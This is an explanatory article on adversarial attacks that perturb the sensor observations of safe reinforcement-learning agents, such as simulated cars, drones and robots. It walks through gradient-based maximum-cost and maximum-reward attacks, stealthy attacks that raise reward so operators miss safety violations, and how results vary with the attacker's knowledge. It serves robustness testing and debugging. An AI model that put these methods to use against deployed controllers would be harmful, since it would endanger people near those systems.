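# Adversarial attacks on the safety of reinforcement-learning agents, and their use in debugging

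## What is an attack on a trained agent's safety?

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a score for how well it did, and adjusts itself to increase its total score over time. Engineers now apply the method to robots, vehicles and power grids, where a bad decision can hurt someone. An adversarial attack deliberately changes what the agent observes, what it does or the world around it to make it fail. An attack on the agent's safety aims to make it break a safety rule, not merely get a low score.

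Such attacks are useful to developers as well as saboteurs. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2024) present a debugging tool with which developers attack their own agent in simulation, see where it fails and then repair it. Even without an attacker, noisy sensors and faulty perception software can distort an agent's observations, as Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. An attack gives some idea of how much harm a distortion of a given size can do, but not how likely that distortion is. For example, a car might fail fatally under one pattern of sensor error that no real sensor will ever produce.

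### A car with a reward and a cost

When a car learns to drive in a simulator, the simulator holds a state at each moment, which is a complete description of the situation, including the car's exact position and speed, the grip of its tyres, and every other vehicle. The car has access only to an observation, a list of sensor readings such as its distance from the lane centre and its sideways speed. It uses the observation to compute an action, which in this example is a steering angle and a throttle setting. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its numerical weights. The action changes the state, the car gets a new observation, and the cycle repeats. An episode is one run from start to finish. In this example, it lasts at most 300 of these steps and ends early if the car crashes.

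After every step, the simulator returns a reward and a cost. The reward increases with the car's speed. The cost is 1 if the car is outside its lane and 0 if it is inside. Binary costs like this are common. For example, *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, assigns one whenever the agent leaves a permitted region in some tasks, and whenever it exceeds a speed limit in others.

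Why not subtract the cost from the reward and be done with it? Because then enough extra speed would pay for a lane departure. The usual framework, the constrained Markov decision process, keeps the two apart. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.) Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, write the problem in essentially this form:

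maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]  subject to  E[ Σ cₜ ] ≤ κ

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, E is the average over many episodes, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and κ is the limit on cost. With κ = 10, the car may spend an average of ten steps per episode outside its lane. Safe reinforcement learning is training that tries to solve this problem.

Because the constraint limits only the average cost, an agent can meet it despite violating safety for a whole episode. For example, a car that keeps its lane for 29 episodes and spends all 300 steps of the thirtieth on the wrong side of the line has a mean cost of 10, which is within the limit. Xu and colleagues also describe a stricter version that limits the cost of every step, but it is harder to train for and fewer researchers have worked on it.

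Training often also leaves behind a critic, which is a learned estimate of the future reward or cost that follows from taking a given action in a given state. Safe agents often have one critic for reward and another for cost. The cost critic is useful to an attacker because it ranks actions by their estimated future cost.

A policy trained in this way can be wrong even if the code has no mistakes. A programmer can fix an ordinary bug by correcting the line that causes it, but no line of code causes a learned weakness. The code that multiplies and adds the weights works as written, yet for certain observations the weights produce a bad action. Perhaps the car seldom drifted fast near the lane centre during training, so there were few chances to correct its response there. The weakness may not recur if the developer trains the car again, because an agent gathers its own training examples and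 the random starting weights influence which situations it meets. Huang, Papernot and colleagues noted in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) that two policies trained for the same task could turn out quite different.

### What an attacker can change, and what it knows

An attacker can alter any part of the loop between the target agent (the trained agent under attack) and its environment, but the agent's weights stay fixed. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by the part of the loop they alter, and most of its examples involve cars.

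An observation attack changes the sensor readings before they reach the policy. It doesn't change the car's actual position, so it does harm only if the false reading leads to a different action. An action attack changes the policy's output, so the wheels turn by a different angle from the one the policy chose. In the harshest form, the action-replacement attack, the attacker replaces the chosen action with a harmful one. Attackers can also act through other agents, for instance by making nearby vehicles speed up or slow down at awkward moments. The sensor readings are then accurate, but the car faces a situation that it handles badly.

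Finally, an attacker can change the agent's surroundings. Huang and colleagues suggested that someone might paint marks on a road to confuse a car's lane-following policy. This example overlaps slightly with attacks on what the agent observes, because the paint physically changes the road but does its damage through what the camera picks up. Tampering during training is a different problem. Jiang, Liu and Kong study it in *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* by planting hidden behaviour in a policy while it learns.

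An attacker's knowledge of the agent matters as much as its access. The survey *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the usual three levels of knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target agent's weights, structure and training method. In a black-box attack, it knows only the agent's inputs and outputs. In a grey-box attack, which falls between these, it knows some of the agent's internals or something about the training environment.

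Researchers use these terms inconsistently, so a claim that an agent fell to a "black-box attack" means little without details of what the attacker knew and had access to. Huang and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has the training environment and, in one variant, also knows the training algorithm, its settings and the network's architecture, that is, everything except the random starting weights. The survey's definitions would make this attacker grey-box. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an attacker who watches the target agent and trains a surrogate, a stand-in model, on the recordings. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who also learns from recordings, but calls the target a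 black box.

### Searching inside a budget

Studies of observation attacks set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the most the attacker may change each observed value. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a car's sensor readings with anything and would always win, so the results would teach us little. (Some studies limit the size of the whole change instead, but the limit per value is the most common.) At each time step, the sensors produce an observation, the attacker changes each number by at most ε, the policy picks an action from the altered numbers, and that action takes effect from the car's real position.

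Suppose the observation has just two numbers, the car's distance to the right of the lane centre (0.50 metres) and the speed at which it is drifting further right (0.20 metres per second). With ε = 0.10, the attacker may report any distance from 0.40 to 0.60 and any drift from 0.10 to 0.30. The attacker looks for the pair that does the most harm.

To choose, the attacker needs a score for each candidate pair (u₁, u₂): the future cost that the critic predicts if the policy acts on that pair while the car stays where it really is. In a white-box attack, the target agent's own networks supply the score. For the example, an invented formula will do:

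L(u₁, u₂) = 1 − u₁ − 25(u₂ − 0.14)²

When the reported distance u₁ is smaller, the car corrects its course less and the predicted cost is higher. The last term makes the predicted cost highest at a reported drift of 0.14, a quirk that training can produce.

Projected gradient ascent searches for the worst pair in small steps. The gradient is the slope of the score with respect to each number, and it tells the attacker whether to raise or lower that number to make the score climb. At (0.50, 0.20) the two slopes are −1 and −3, so both numbers should fall. The attacker ignores the sizes, keeps only the signs, moves each number by a fixed step α, and pulls back any number that has left its permitted range. That last part is the "projection". As a formula:

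next u = clip( u + α · sign(∇L(u)) )

With α = 0.03 the search goes as follows.

| Step | Reported distance | Reported drift | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.40 (pulled back from 0.38) | 0.14 | 0.60 |

At step 2 the drift reaches its worst value and its slope becomes zero, so only the distance keeps changing. The fast gradient sign method, an older technique that needs less computation, takes a single step of the full size ε. Here it would land on (0.40, 0.10), overshoot the worst drift value and score 0.56. The difference between the two methods is small in two dimensions with a gentle formula, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes the many-step version as much more effective, especially against models trained to resist attack,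 and as the standard test for defences. Fan and colleagues take 25 steps of 0.05ε each and restart the search whenever the robot receives a new observation.

A search of this kind can miss the worst observation in the permitted range. It climbs the nearest slope, and because a real network's score has many peaks, it may stop at a minor one. The size of ε is also meaningful only relative to the sensor's units. Because Fan and colleagues measure changes in each environment's raw sensor values, their budgets are 0.05 to 0.20 in most of their simulated robot tasks but only 0.003 to 0.007 in a driving simulator. The smaller budgets do not mean that the driving attack is gentler.

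### From lost points to broken rules

These methods came from image recognition. Before 2017, researchers had found that tiny, carefully computed changes to a picture, invisible to a person, could make a neural network misclassify it. Huang and colleagues applied the idea to policies that play games. They trained agents on four Atari games with three training algorithms, and fed each policy slightly altered screen images while it played. Around the same time, Behzadan and Munir reported the same susceptibility in one type of game-playing agent.

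An attack on an image classifier can push it away from the correct label, but a game has no such label, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the trained policy plays well and treated its preferred action as correct. They then used the fast gradient sign method to make that action less likely. In many cases, changing each pixel by 0.001, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), cut the agent's score by half or more. When the attacker could instead make large changes to a few pixels, the best attack in Pong was to draw a fake ball below the real one. The agent missed the real ball and lost the point.

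An ordinary 8-bit image file stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so a change of 0.001 is lost when the picture is saved. An attacker could not deliver it through a normal screen or camera, and would have to alter the image in software after it arrives. The result is better evidence of how fragile the networks were than of a practical threat.

In these experiments, an attack succeeded if it lowered the agent's average reward. That is a reasonable test for a game but not for the car. An attack that makes the car crawl along in its lane ruins the reward but endangers nobody, while one that makes it cut corners is dangerous but might leave the reward intact. Later attacks target the cost instead, and researchers need measures of safety to judge them.

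Episode cost is the total cost over one episode, which for the car is the number of steps it spends outside its lane. Violation rate can mean either the share of episodes with at least one violation or the share of all steps driven that are violations, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani use a further measure, Safety(%), which is the number of steps completed before a violation divided by the maximum length of an episode. An episode without a violation scores 100%. If the car first leaves its lane after 90 of 300 steps, it scores 30%. The measure fits their tasks, in which any violation ends the episode, and it gives a higher score to an agent that lasts longer. However, a car that drives off the road after step 299 scores 99.7%, almost the same as one that never leaves its lane.

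The measures can give very different results when an attack ends episodes early. The numbers below are invented, with ten episodes in each row. The nudging attack makes the car cross the line repeatedly. The crash attack sends it out of its lane after 12 steps and into a barrier at step 20. Safety(%) here counts the steps before the first crossing, even though the car keeps driving afterwards.

| | Steps per episode | Episodes with a violation | Mean episode cost | Violations per step driven | Safety(%) |
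|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 300 | 2 of 10 | 6 | 2% | 95% |
| Nudging attack | 300 | 10 of 10 | 45 | 15% | 30% |
| Crash attack | 20 | 10 of 10 | 8 | 40% | 4% |

The crash attack's episode cost is barely higher than the cost with no attack. The car stays under its limit of κ = 10, so an agent that hits a barrier every time still formally satisfies its safety constraint. But the crash attack's violation rate per step is far higher than the nudging attack's. Its episode cost is low because episode cost is the rate per step multiplied by the number of steps, and the car drives for very few steps before it crashes.

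This happens in experiments. Fan and colleagues attacked a simulated drone that had to circle without crossing a boundary. As they raised the budget from 0.01 to 0.20, the share of steps in violation rose from 9.2% to 26.4%, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. At the larger budgets, the total cost per episode fell. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) warns of the same problem during training, where an agent might learn to end its episodes early and so appear cautious.

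The violation rate per step still misses some failures, because it counts only what the designer defined as a violation. In the driving simulator that Fan and colleagues used, only speeding counts. A collision or a trip off the road ends the episode without adding a violation. They report such endings separately, and for their tests on a physical robot they changed the scoring so that every step remaining after the robot leaves the track counts as a violation. Under that rule, the crash attack in the table would have a violation rate of 96%, compared with 15% for the nudging attack.

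## Which changes to its observations make a safe agent break its constraints?

An attacker searching for changes within a budget needs a score to maximize, and the choice of score determines what kind of failure the search finds. For the drifting car, the score was the predicted future cost. Liu and colleagues tried several scores on simulated robots and found that raising the robot's reward often does as much harm as raising its cost directly, and sometimes more, even though reward measures how well the robot does its job. Their explanation starts with how a cost limit affects the choice of policies.

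### Tempting policies

A policy is feasible if its expected cost stays within the limit κ. The optimal policy, π\*, is the feasible policy that earns the most reward. Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than π\*. For example, the optimal policy for a car might slow down for bends so that the car mostly keeps its lane, while a tempting policy takes them at full speed and cuts the corners.

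Write V_r(π) and V_c(π) for the expected total reward and cost of a policy π, with later steps discounted as before. Every tempting policy breaks the constraint, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose a tempting policy π′ met the constraint, so that V_c(π′) ≤ κ and V_r(π′) > V_r(π\*).
2. Then π′ would be a feasible policy with more reward than π\*, which is impossible because π\* has the most reward of all feasible policies. So V_c(π′) > κ.

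The proof uses only the definitions, so it holds for any robot and any kind of network. It is vacuous if the limit is so loose that the highest-reward policy already meets it, because then no tempting policies exist. Ordinary reinforcement learning would find a safe policy in that case. Liu and colleagues exclude such problems.

They also prove that, whenever tempting policies exist, the optimal policy uses up its whole cost allowance: V_c(π\*) = κ. To see why, suppose the limit is 10 and someone claims that the best safe policy for the car earns a reward of 500 at a cost of 4. A tempting policy earns 620 at a cost of 64. Now let the car draw lots before each episode, so that it follows the tempting policy one time in ten and the "best" policy otherwise. Its average cost is 0.1 × 64 + 0.9 × 4 = 10, which is exactly the limit, and its average reward is 0.1 × 620 + 0.9 × 500 = 512. The mixture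 is feasible and beats 500, so the claim was wrong. The same trick works whenever some allowance is left over. The share of episodes to give to the tempting policy is

α = (κ − V_c(π\*)) / (V_c(π′) − V_c(π\*))

This argument needs two assumptions. The constraint has to apply to the average over many episodes, because the mixed car breaks it badly in a tenth of them. The car also has to remember the result of the draw for the whole episode, which an ordinary policy can't do because it uses only the current observation. Liu and colleagues therefore include policies with this memory. They remark that most environments don't need this addition because some ordinary policy will have a cost of exactly κ. That remark is weaker than the proof, since a policy with a cost of exactly κ need not have the highest reward.

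Trained agents are not optimal either. Liu and colleagues set a cost limit of 5, and in four of their six tasks the trained agents had a mean episode cost below 1.5. But an agent with a low cost can still be close to danger. A car that drives just under the speed limit has a cost of zero, and a small error is enough to push it over the limit.

### Three scores for an attacker

Let ν be the attacker's rule for turning the true state s into a false reading s̃ within the budget. (Liu and colleagues treat the observation as the full state, so one letter serves for both.) The attacked agent computes its action from ν(s) instead of s. Its behaviour under attack is therefore just another policy, written π∘ν, and the results above apply to it. The two attacks that Liu and colleagues propose have simple goals:

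maximum-cost attack: choose ν to maximise V_c(π∘ν)

maximum-reward attack: choose ν to maximise V_r(π∘ν)

Each goal has a best rule that involves no randomness. From the attacker's side, the frozen agent is part of the environment and picking a false reading is an action, so the attacker faces an ordinary decision problem of the kind that always has a deterministic best policy. Finding that rule would mean planning over the whole episode, though, and Liu and colleagues use a shortcut. They score each candidate reading s̃ as in the earlier car example: the cost critic, written Q_c, rates the action ã that the policy would choose, taken from the true state s. The attacker keeps the candidate with the highest score:

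ν_MC(s) = the s̃ within budget that maximises E[ Q_c(s, ã) ], where ã is drawn from π(· | s̃)

ν_MR(s) = the same, with the reward critic Q_r in place of Q_c

The search is a close relative of the projected gradient ascent shown earlier. It follows the gradient itself and not only its signs:

next s̃ = Proj( s̃ + η · ∇Q(s, π(s̃)) )

Here η is the step size, and Proj does the same job as clip did earlier. The paper's appendix prints a minus sign instead of the plus, which would find the lowest score rather than the highest, so anyone who reimplements the attack should check the sign. Liu and colleagues allow up to 200 updates per reading and stop early once the score settles. A search takes less than 10 milliseconds.

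The shortcut makes the attack greedy, because the critic scores each change as if the tampering ended after one step, while the real attacker tampers at every step. An attack that does nothing harmful for a while, to lead the car somewhere it can't escape from, would score badly, so the attacker wouldn't use it. The guarantee that a best rule exists applies to the full planning problem, not to this shortcut.

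Liu and colleagues compare their attacks with an older one that uses no critic. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the maximal action difference attack, or MAD. It looks for the reading that changes the agent's action the most. If the policy draws its actions from a bell curve with average μ and spread Σ, MAD maximises

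(μ(s) − μ(s̃))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(s̃))

This is the squared distance between the policy's average action on the true observation and its average action on the corrupted one, relative to how much the policy's actions normally vary. The distance and its slope are both zero at the true observation, so the search needs some random noise to move away from it.

Each of the three scores can lead to a different choice of reading. In the invented example below, the car is again drifting to the right. Steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and throttle from −1 (full brake) to 1.

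| Reading | Steering | Throttle | Change in action | Predicted reward | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 2 |
| A | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 112 | 9 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 95 | 14 |
| C | −0.2 | −0.8 | 1.30 | 40 | 0 |

The maximum-reward attack picks A, and the car speeds up. The maximum-cost attack picks B, and the car steers out of its lane. MAD picks C, and the car brakes hard and stays safe.

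### How more reward causes danger and hides it

If the maximum-reward attack raises an optimal safe agent's reward at all, the attacked agent follows a tempting policy, and every tempting policy breaks the constraint. The attacker doesn't need a cost critic or a definition of a violation. The designers imposed the constraint because the most rewarding behaviour is unsafe, and the attack undoes its effect.

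The guarantee holds only if the agent is optimal and the budget is large enough for the attack to raise the reward above the optimum. If the agent is good but not optimal, an attack might raise its reward by correcting some poor driving, without making it break any limit.

Raising the reward can also hide the attack. Liu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if the agent's reward doesn't fall. They argue that operators can easily monitor progress and speed, while a safety signal may be a yes or no that changes only after the robot has hit something. Few people would set an alarm for a vehicle that arrives early, as they would for one that arrives late. They concede that an operator who watched for changes in both directions would be harder to fool. The argument is also weaker when the constraint itself is easy to monitor. If the constraint is a speed limit, an operator with a reliable speedometer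 will catch the attack however high the reward is.

Attacks designed for ordinary reinforcement learning try to reduce reward, which can make a safe agent safer. Liu and colleagues ran a reward-minimising attack on undefended agents in four tasks, and the agents' mean episode cost stayed below 1.2 in each. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) makes a related point about adversaries that disturb the world rather than the sensors. The disturbance that reduces reward most is not necessarily the one that harms safety most, so a defence that prepares for a single adversary whose goal combines the two may fail.

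### A bound on the damage

Liu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the extra cost that one false reading can cause. If the attacker falsifies only the current reading, in state s, the expected future cost rises by at most

2Lε ( p_s·C_m + γ·C_m / (1 − γ) )

L measures how sensitive the policy is to its input, so a change of size d in the reading shifts the probability of any set of actions by at most L·d. C_m is the highest possible cost of a single step. p_s is the highest chance, over all actions available in state s, that the next state is unsafe.

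The proof multiplies the largest possible change in the action probabilities by the largest possible cost of an action. The false reading can change the probabilities by at most 2Lε in total, counting both increases and decreases. Any action that becomes more likely can incur a cost of at most p_s·C_m on the next step and at most γ·C_m/(1 − γ) after that, which is the discounted cost of a full violation on every later step.

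With L = 1, ε = 0.05, p_s = 0.2, C_m = 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front is 0.1 and the term in brackets is 0.2 + 99 = 99.2, so the bound is about 9.9.

Liu and colleagues read the p_s term as a sign that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. That may be good advice, but the bound barely supports it. The bound rises only from 9.90, when the agent is so far from danger that p_s = 0, to 10.00, when some action leads straight into danger and p_s = 1. The second term is much larger than the p_s term because the proof assumes that one bad action can ruin the rest of the episode. A real agent would usually recover once the readings were correct again.

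A second bound covers an attack on every step of the episode:

V_c(π∘ν) ≤ κ + 2LεC_m ( 1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)² ) ( max p_s + γ/(1 − γ) )

With the same numbers and κ = 5, the bound comes to about 20,600. But the discounted cost can never exceed C_m/(1 − γ) = 100, even for an agent that violates the constraint on every step, so the bound rules nothing out. With L = 1, it drops below 100 only when ε is under about 0.0024. Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because it shrinks to κ as ε or L goes to zero. It does, but the bound is uninformative at the budgets they test, which are ten to twenty times larger than 0.0024.

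*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* extends the one-step bound to teams in which an attacker falsifies the readings of m agents. The bound grows with m², which suggests that attacking more agents does more damage than enlarging the budget. In at least one case, the measured damage grew more slowly than m². On a simulated robot-hand task with six cooperating agents, the maximum-cost attack raised one team's cost from 66 to 97 with one victim, 119 with two and 123 with three.

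### Five attacks on undefended agents

To test the attacks, Liu and colleagues trained a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant" on two tasks. In the Run task, the robot earns reward for covering distance between two boundaries, and incurs cost if it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for moving fast around a large circle, but the safe region is narrower than the circle, so it has to cut off the sides to stay safe. In both tasks, the robot can earn more reward by violating the constraints, either by speeding in Run or by following the full circle in Circle.

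Liu and colleagues trained the agents with PPO-Lagrangian, a common method that subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward and raises the penalty while the cost is over the limit. For each task, they trained agents from five random starts and tested each for 50 episodes under every attack, with ε = 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant. The attacks were MAD, their own two attacks, uniform random noise, and an adaptive version of MAD that changes observations only in the tenth of states with the highest predicted cost. The table gives the mean episode cost, with the mean reward in brackets.

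| Task (steps) | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Adaptive MAD | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run (200) | 0.2 (561) | 16.7 (553) | 0.0 (501) | 3.7 (559) | 184.0 (625) | 184.1 (625) |
| Drone-Run (100) | 0.0 (346) | 20.5 (347) | 48.3 (351) | 1.8 (345) | 79.0 (340) | 78.8 (359) |
| Ant-Run (200) | 1.3 (703) | 2.2 (700) | 7.1 (692) | 2.5 (702) | 65.6 (693) | 120.7 (714) |
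| Car-Circle (300) | 1.3 (447) | 29.6 (404) | 4.9 (181) | 21.9 (407) | 38.6 (248) | 89.2 (296) |
| Drone-Circle (300) | 4.6 (707) | 14.3 (659) | 42.0 (265) | 29.0 (635) | 24.1 (153) | 20.0 (122) |
| Ant-Circle (300) | 4.5 (187) | 4.9 (184) | 4.9 (178) | 5.3 (185) | 67.4 (186) | 80.6 (232) |

The two new attacks cause the highest cost in five of the six tasks. On Car-Run, both raise the mean episode cost from 0.16 to 184 and the reward from 561 to 625, so an operator who watched only the reward would think the car had improved.

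A cost of 184 in 200 steps probably means that the car drove slightly over the speed limit for almost the whole episode. The cost is yes-or-no, so a step just over the limit counts the same as a step at twice the limit. The reward in the Run tasks is mostly distance covered, so an 11% rise suggests that the car drove about 11% faster. If it normally stays just under the limit, it was then roughly a tenth over. The cost also barely varied between episodes (its standard deviation was below 1), which fits a car that takes about 16 steps to pass the limit and then stays above it.

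This would also explain why such small changes have such large effects, since an agent that drives right up to a limit needs only a slightly false reading to cross it. If so, slower agents should resist better, and there is some evidence that they do. Liu and colleagues attacked Car-Run agents trained by another method, FOCOPS, which earned a reward of 509 without an attack. Their cost rose only to 27 under the maximum-cost attack. Fan and colleagues later tested FOCOPS cars that also drove more slowly than PPO-Lagrangian ones. The FOCOPS cars had no violations at budgets up to 0.10, and a cost of 29 to 68 at 0.20, compared with 257 for the PPO-Lagrangian car. The two methods differ in more than speed, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, but it is better evidence for keeping a margin than the bound is.

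Agents trained with FOCOPS and CVPO were vulnerable too, so the weakness isn't limited to PPO-Lagrangian. On Car-Circle, the maximum-reward attack raised the cost of FOCOPS agents from 0 to 49, and the maximum-cost attack raised the cost of CVPO agents from almost 0 to 98.

### Why a big change in action can be harmless

MAD is a weaker attack than random noise on both car tasks, and on Car-Run it leaves the car slightly safer than no attack does. On Car-Circle, MAD cuts the reward from 447 to 181, so the car is barely doing its task, and a car that doesn't get round the circle seldom reaches the edge of the safe region. Random noise leaves it driving at nearly full performance close to the boundary, where small mistakes can carry it across. A developer who tested this car only with MAD would wrongly conclude that it was robust, because random noise alone makes it break its cost limit.

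MAD is more effective against the drone, raising its cost to 48 on Drone-Run and 42 on Drone-Circle, far above the cost under random noise. The harm from a large change in action depends on how the robot moves when it loses control, and presumably a drone that makes violent wrong movements flies out of bounds, while a car slows down or turns in on itself.

An agent collects its cost in only a few of the states it visits. Tampering in the others wastes effort and may drive the agent away from the risky states. Adaptive MAD therefore ranks states by the cost critic's prediction and applies ordinary MAD only in the top tenth. On Car-Circle, this raises the cost from MAD's 4.9 to 21.9, and the reward recovers to 407 because the car is undisturbed most of the time.

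Liu and colleagues describe the adaptive version as stronger than MAD, but it does more harm on only half of their tasks. On Drone-Run it causes a cost of 1.8, compared with 48.3 for MAD, and it also does less harm on Ant-Run and Drone-Circle. The adaptive version waits to attack until the critic predicts danger, which works poorly if an earlier attack could have made the robot lose control, or if the critic fails to predict the danger.

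### Where the new attacks fall short

On Drone-Circle, the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks cause less cost than either form of MAD. They are also far from stealthy, as the reward falls from 707 to 153 and 122 respectively. The cost may be lower because the drone crashes early, before it can accumulate much. Fan and colleagues saw this happen to one of the same released drones under their own attack, but Liu and colleagues don't report how often episodes ended early, so their figures don't show whether it happened here. Episode costs also vary widely under the maximum-cost attack, with a standard deviation (30) larger than the mean (24).

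On Car-Circle, the maximum-reward attack also fails to raise the reward, which drops from 447 to 296. The cost still reaches 89, but the theory doesn't explain this, because an agent whose reward has fallen has not been tempted in the sense used in the proof. More likely, the greedy search or an inaccurate critic sends the car somewhere both unrewarding and unsafe.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the quality of the critics matters a great deal. They tried blends of the two scores and found no clear trend in which proportions worked best. On Car-Circle, a blend of three parts cost to one part reward reached a cost of 85, more than twice that reached with the cost score alone. The blend could have done better because the cost critic was the weaker of the two. A safe agent receives a reward at every step but seldom a cost, so its cost critic has fewer informative examples to learn from.

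Zhang and colleagues had already shown that attacking an agent with a poor critic can make it look much more robust than it is. They attacked a simulated two-legged walker that normally scored about 4,620. An attack guided by the critic left over from training only lowered the score to 4,589. They then trained a new critic for the finished policy, with a penalty that stopped its estimates from jumping when an action changed slightly. An attack guided by this critic lowered the same agent's score to 914.

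The problem also appeared on a physical robot. Fan and colleagues attacked a small car on an indoor track, and a maximum-cost attack drove it off the track in only 3 of 10 runs. The cost critic's output barely changed across the readings within the attack's budget, and following its slight slope mostly made the car slow down. The critic also scored situations rather than actions, so they had to adapt the attack. A version of MAD that used the gradients of the robot's own policy drove the car off the track in all 5 of its runs, reversing the ranking from the simulated cars.

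Results on teams of agents are just as mixed. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested the same attacks in the robot-hand task on teams trained by four methods. When three agents in a MAPPO-Lagrangian team were attacked, random noise and MAD caused no cost, while the maximum-cost attack caused a cost of 18.6 and the maximum-reward attack 9.4, both with the reward slightly above normal. In a team trained by another method, MACPO, random noise caused a higher cost (129) than either critic-guided attack (123 and 118), but these differences are much smaller than the variation between episodes.

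In some of these tests, the harm peaked at a medium budget and then fell. The worst possible attack can't get weaker as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every reading that a smaller one does. When the measured harm falls, either the search has missed the worst readings, the critic has scored them wrongly, or the episodes are ending early. None of these means that the agent copes better with larger errors, so a developer who sees such a drop should first suspect the attack.

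## How much must an attacker know about the agent?

The attacks that Liu and colleagues propose require access to the target agent's policy and critics, which an outsider seldom has. Other researchers have removed this knowledge piece by piece to see how much harm an attacker can still do. An attacker that knows less usually causes fewer safety violations, but it can make up for much of what it lacks by training its own models.

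### Reversing a safety rule

Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, compare attackers with different amounts of knowledge against the same agents. Their attack starts from the agent's safety rule, written in signal temporal logic, which is a formal language for stating what a system must do over time. In one of their tasks, PointGoal, a simulated robot has to reach a goal without entering any of three hazards. The rule is

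Φ = eventually (d_g < r_g) and always (d_c > r_c)

Here d_g is the distance to the goal, d_c is the distance to the nearest hazard, and r_g and r_c are the radii of the goal and the hazards.

Under this rule, any run of the robot has a robustness value, which is positive if the run obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. The size of the value is the margin by which the run does so. Each comparison's score is the distance by which it holds or fails. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of its two parts. In the invented run below, the goal has a radius of 0.3 and each hazard has a radius of 0.2.

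| Step | Distance to goal | Goal margin | Distance to hazard | Hazard margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −1.7 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.1 | −0.8 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The goal part scores 0.1 (its highest value) and the hazard part scores 0.15 (its lowest), so the run scores 0.1, the lower of the two. If the robot had clipped a hazard at step 2 with a margin of −0.05, the run would have scored −0.05 however well it ended. Jiang and colleagues train their agents with this value as the reward, so they don't have to design one by hand.

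The attacker reverses the safety requirement, so "always stay outside the hazards" becomes "eventually enter a hazard" and the score changes sign. The attacker then works in two stages at every time step.

1. It picks a harmful action. If it knows the transition function (the rule by which an action changes the state), it computes the action that leaves the smallest hazard margin at the next step. If it doesn't, it trains an attack policy beforehand, with the reversed rule as the reward. That policy learns to drive into hazards, so its choice in any state will serve as the harmful action.
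2. It looks for a false reading that makes the target agent choose that action, or something close to it. The search is the same projected gradient method as before, except that it goes downhill, to shrink the distance between the target's action and the harmful one. If the attacker doesn't know the target's policy, it runs the search on a surrogate.

The second stage often only partly succeeds. Suppose the harmful action is to steer at 0.9 to the right, and the robot would normally steer at −0.2. The best false reading within the budget might bring the steering to 0.4, which may not be enough to make the robot hit something.

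The attacker also rejects any reading that makes the goal look further away than it is, so an operator who computes progress from the sensors sees nothing wrong. This hides the tampering for a while, but the operator can still see that fewer runs reach the goal. With full knowledge of the agent and a budget of 0.15, the attack cut the share of PointGoal runs that reached the goal from over 95% to 19.6%.

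An attack that only lowers this agent's reward keeps the robot away from the goal but doesn't specifically bring it near a hazard. This is because the goal part is negative and the hazard part is positive while the robot is on its way, so the reward equals the goal part.

### What each piece of knowledge is worth

Jiang and colleagues ran each attack 500 times from random starting points on four simulated systems. These were PointGoal; a car that must circle at speed without hitting a wall; an electric motor that must turn to one angle while avoiding two others; and a bicycle model with a target speed and steering angle. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation at ε = 0.15.

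| Attacker's knowledge | PointGoal | Car | Motor | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | under 2 | under 2 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Policy and transition function (white-box) | 74.6 | 90.4 | 46.0 | 46.2 |
| Policy only (grey-box) | 62.4 | 32.6 | 41.2 | 38.6 |
| Transition function only (grey-box) | 52.0 | 26.8 | 24.4 | 35.6 |
| Neither (black-box) | 38.6 | 19.2 | 22.4 | 28.8 |
| Neither, using MAD | 11.4 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 20.0 |

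On the car, knowing both the policy and the transition function helps an attacker far more than knowing either alone. An attacker that knows only the policy can induce the action it wants but has to guess which action is harmful, while one that knows only the transition function can identify a harmful action but has to guess how to make the agent take it.

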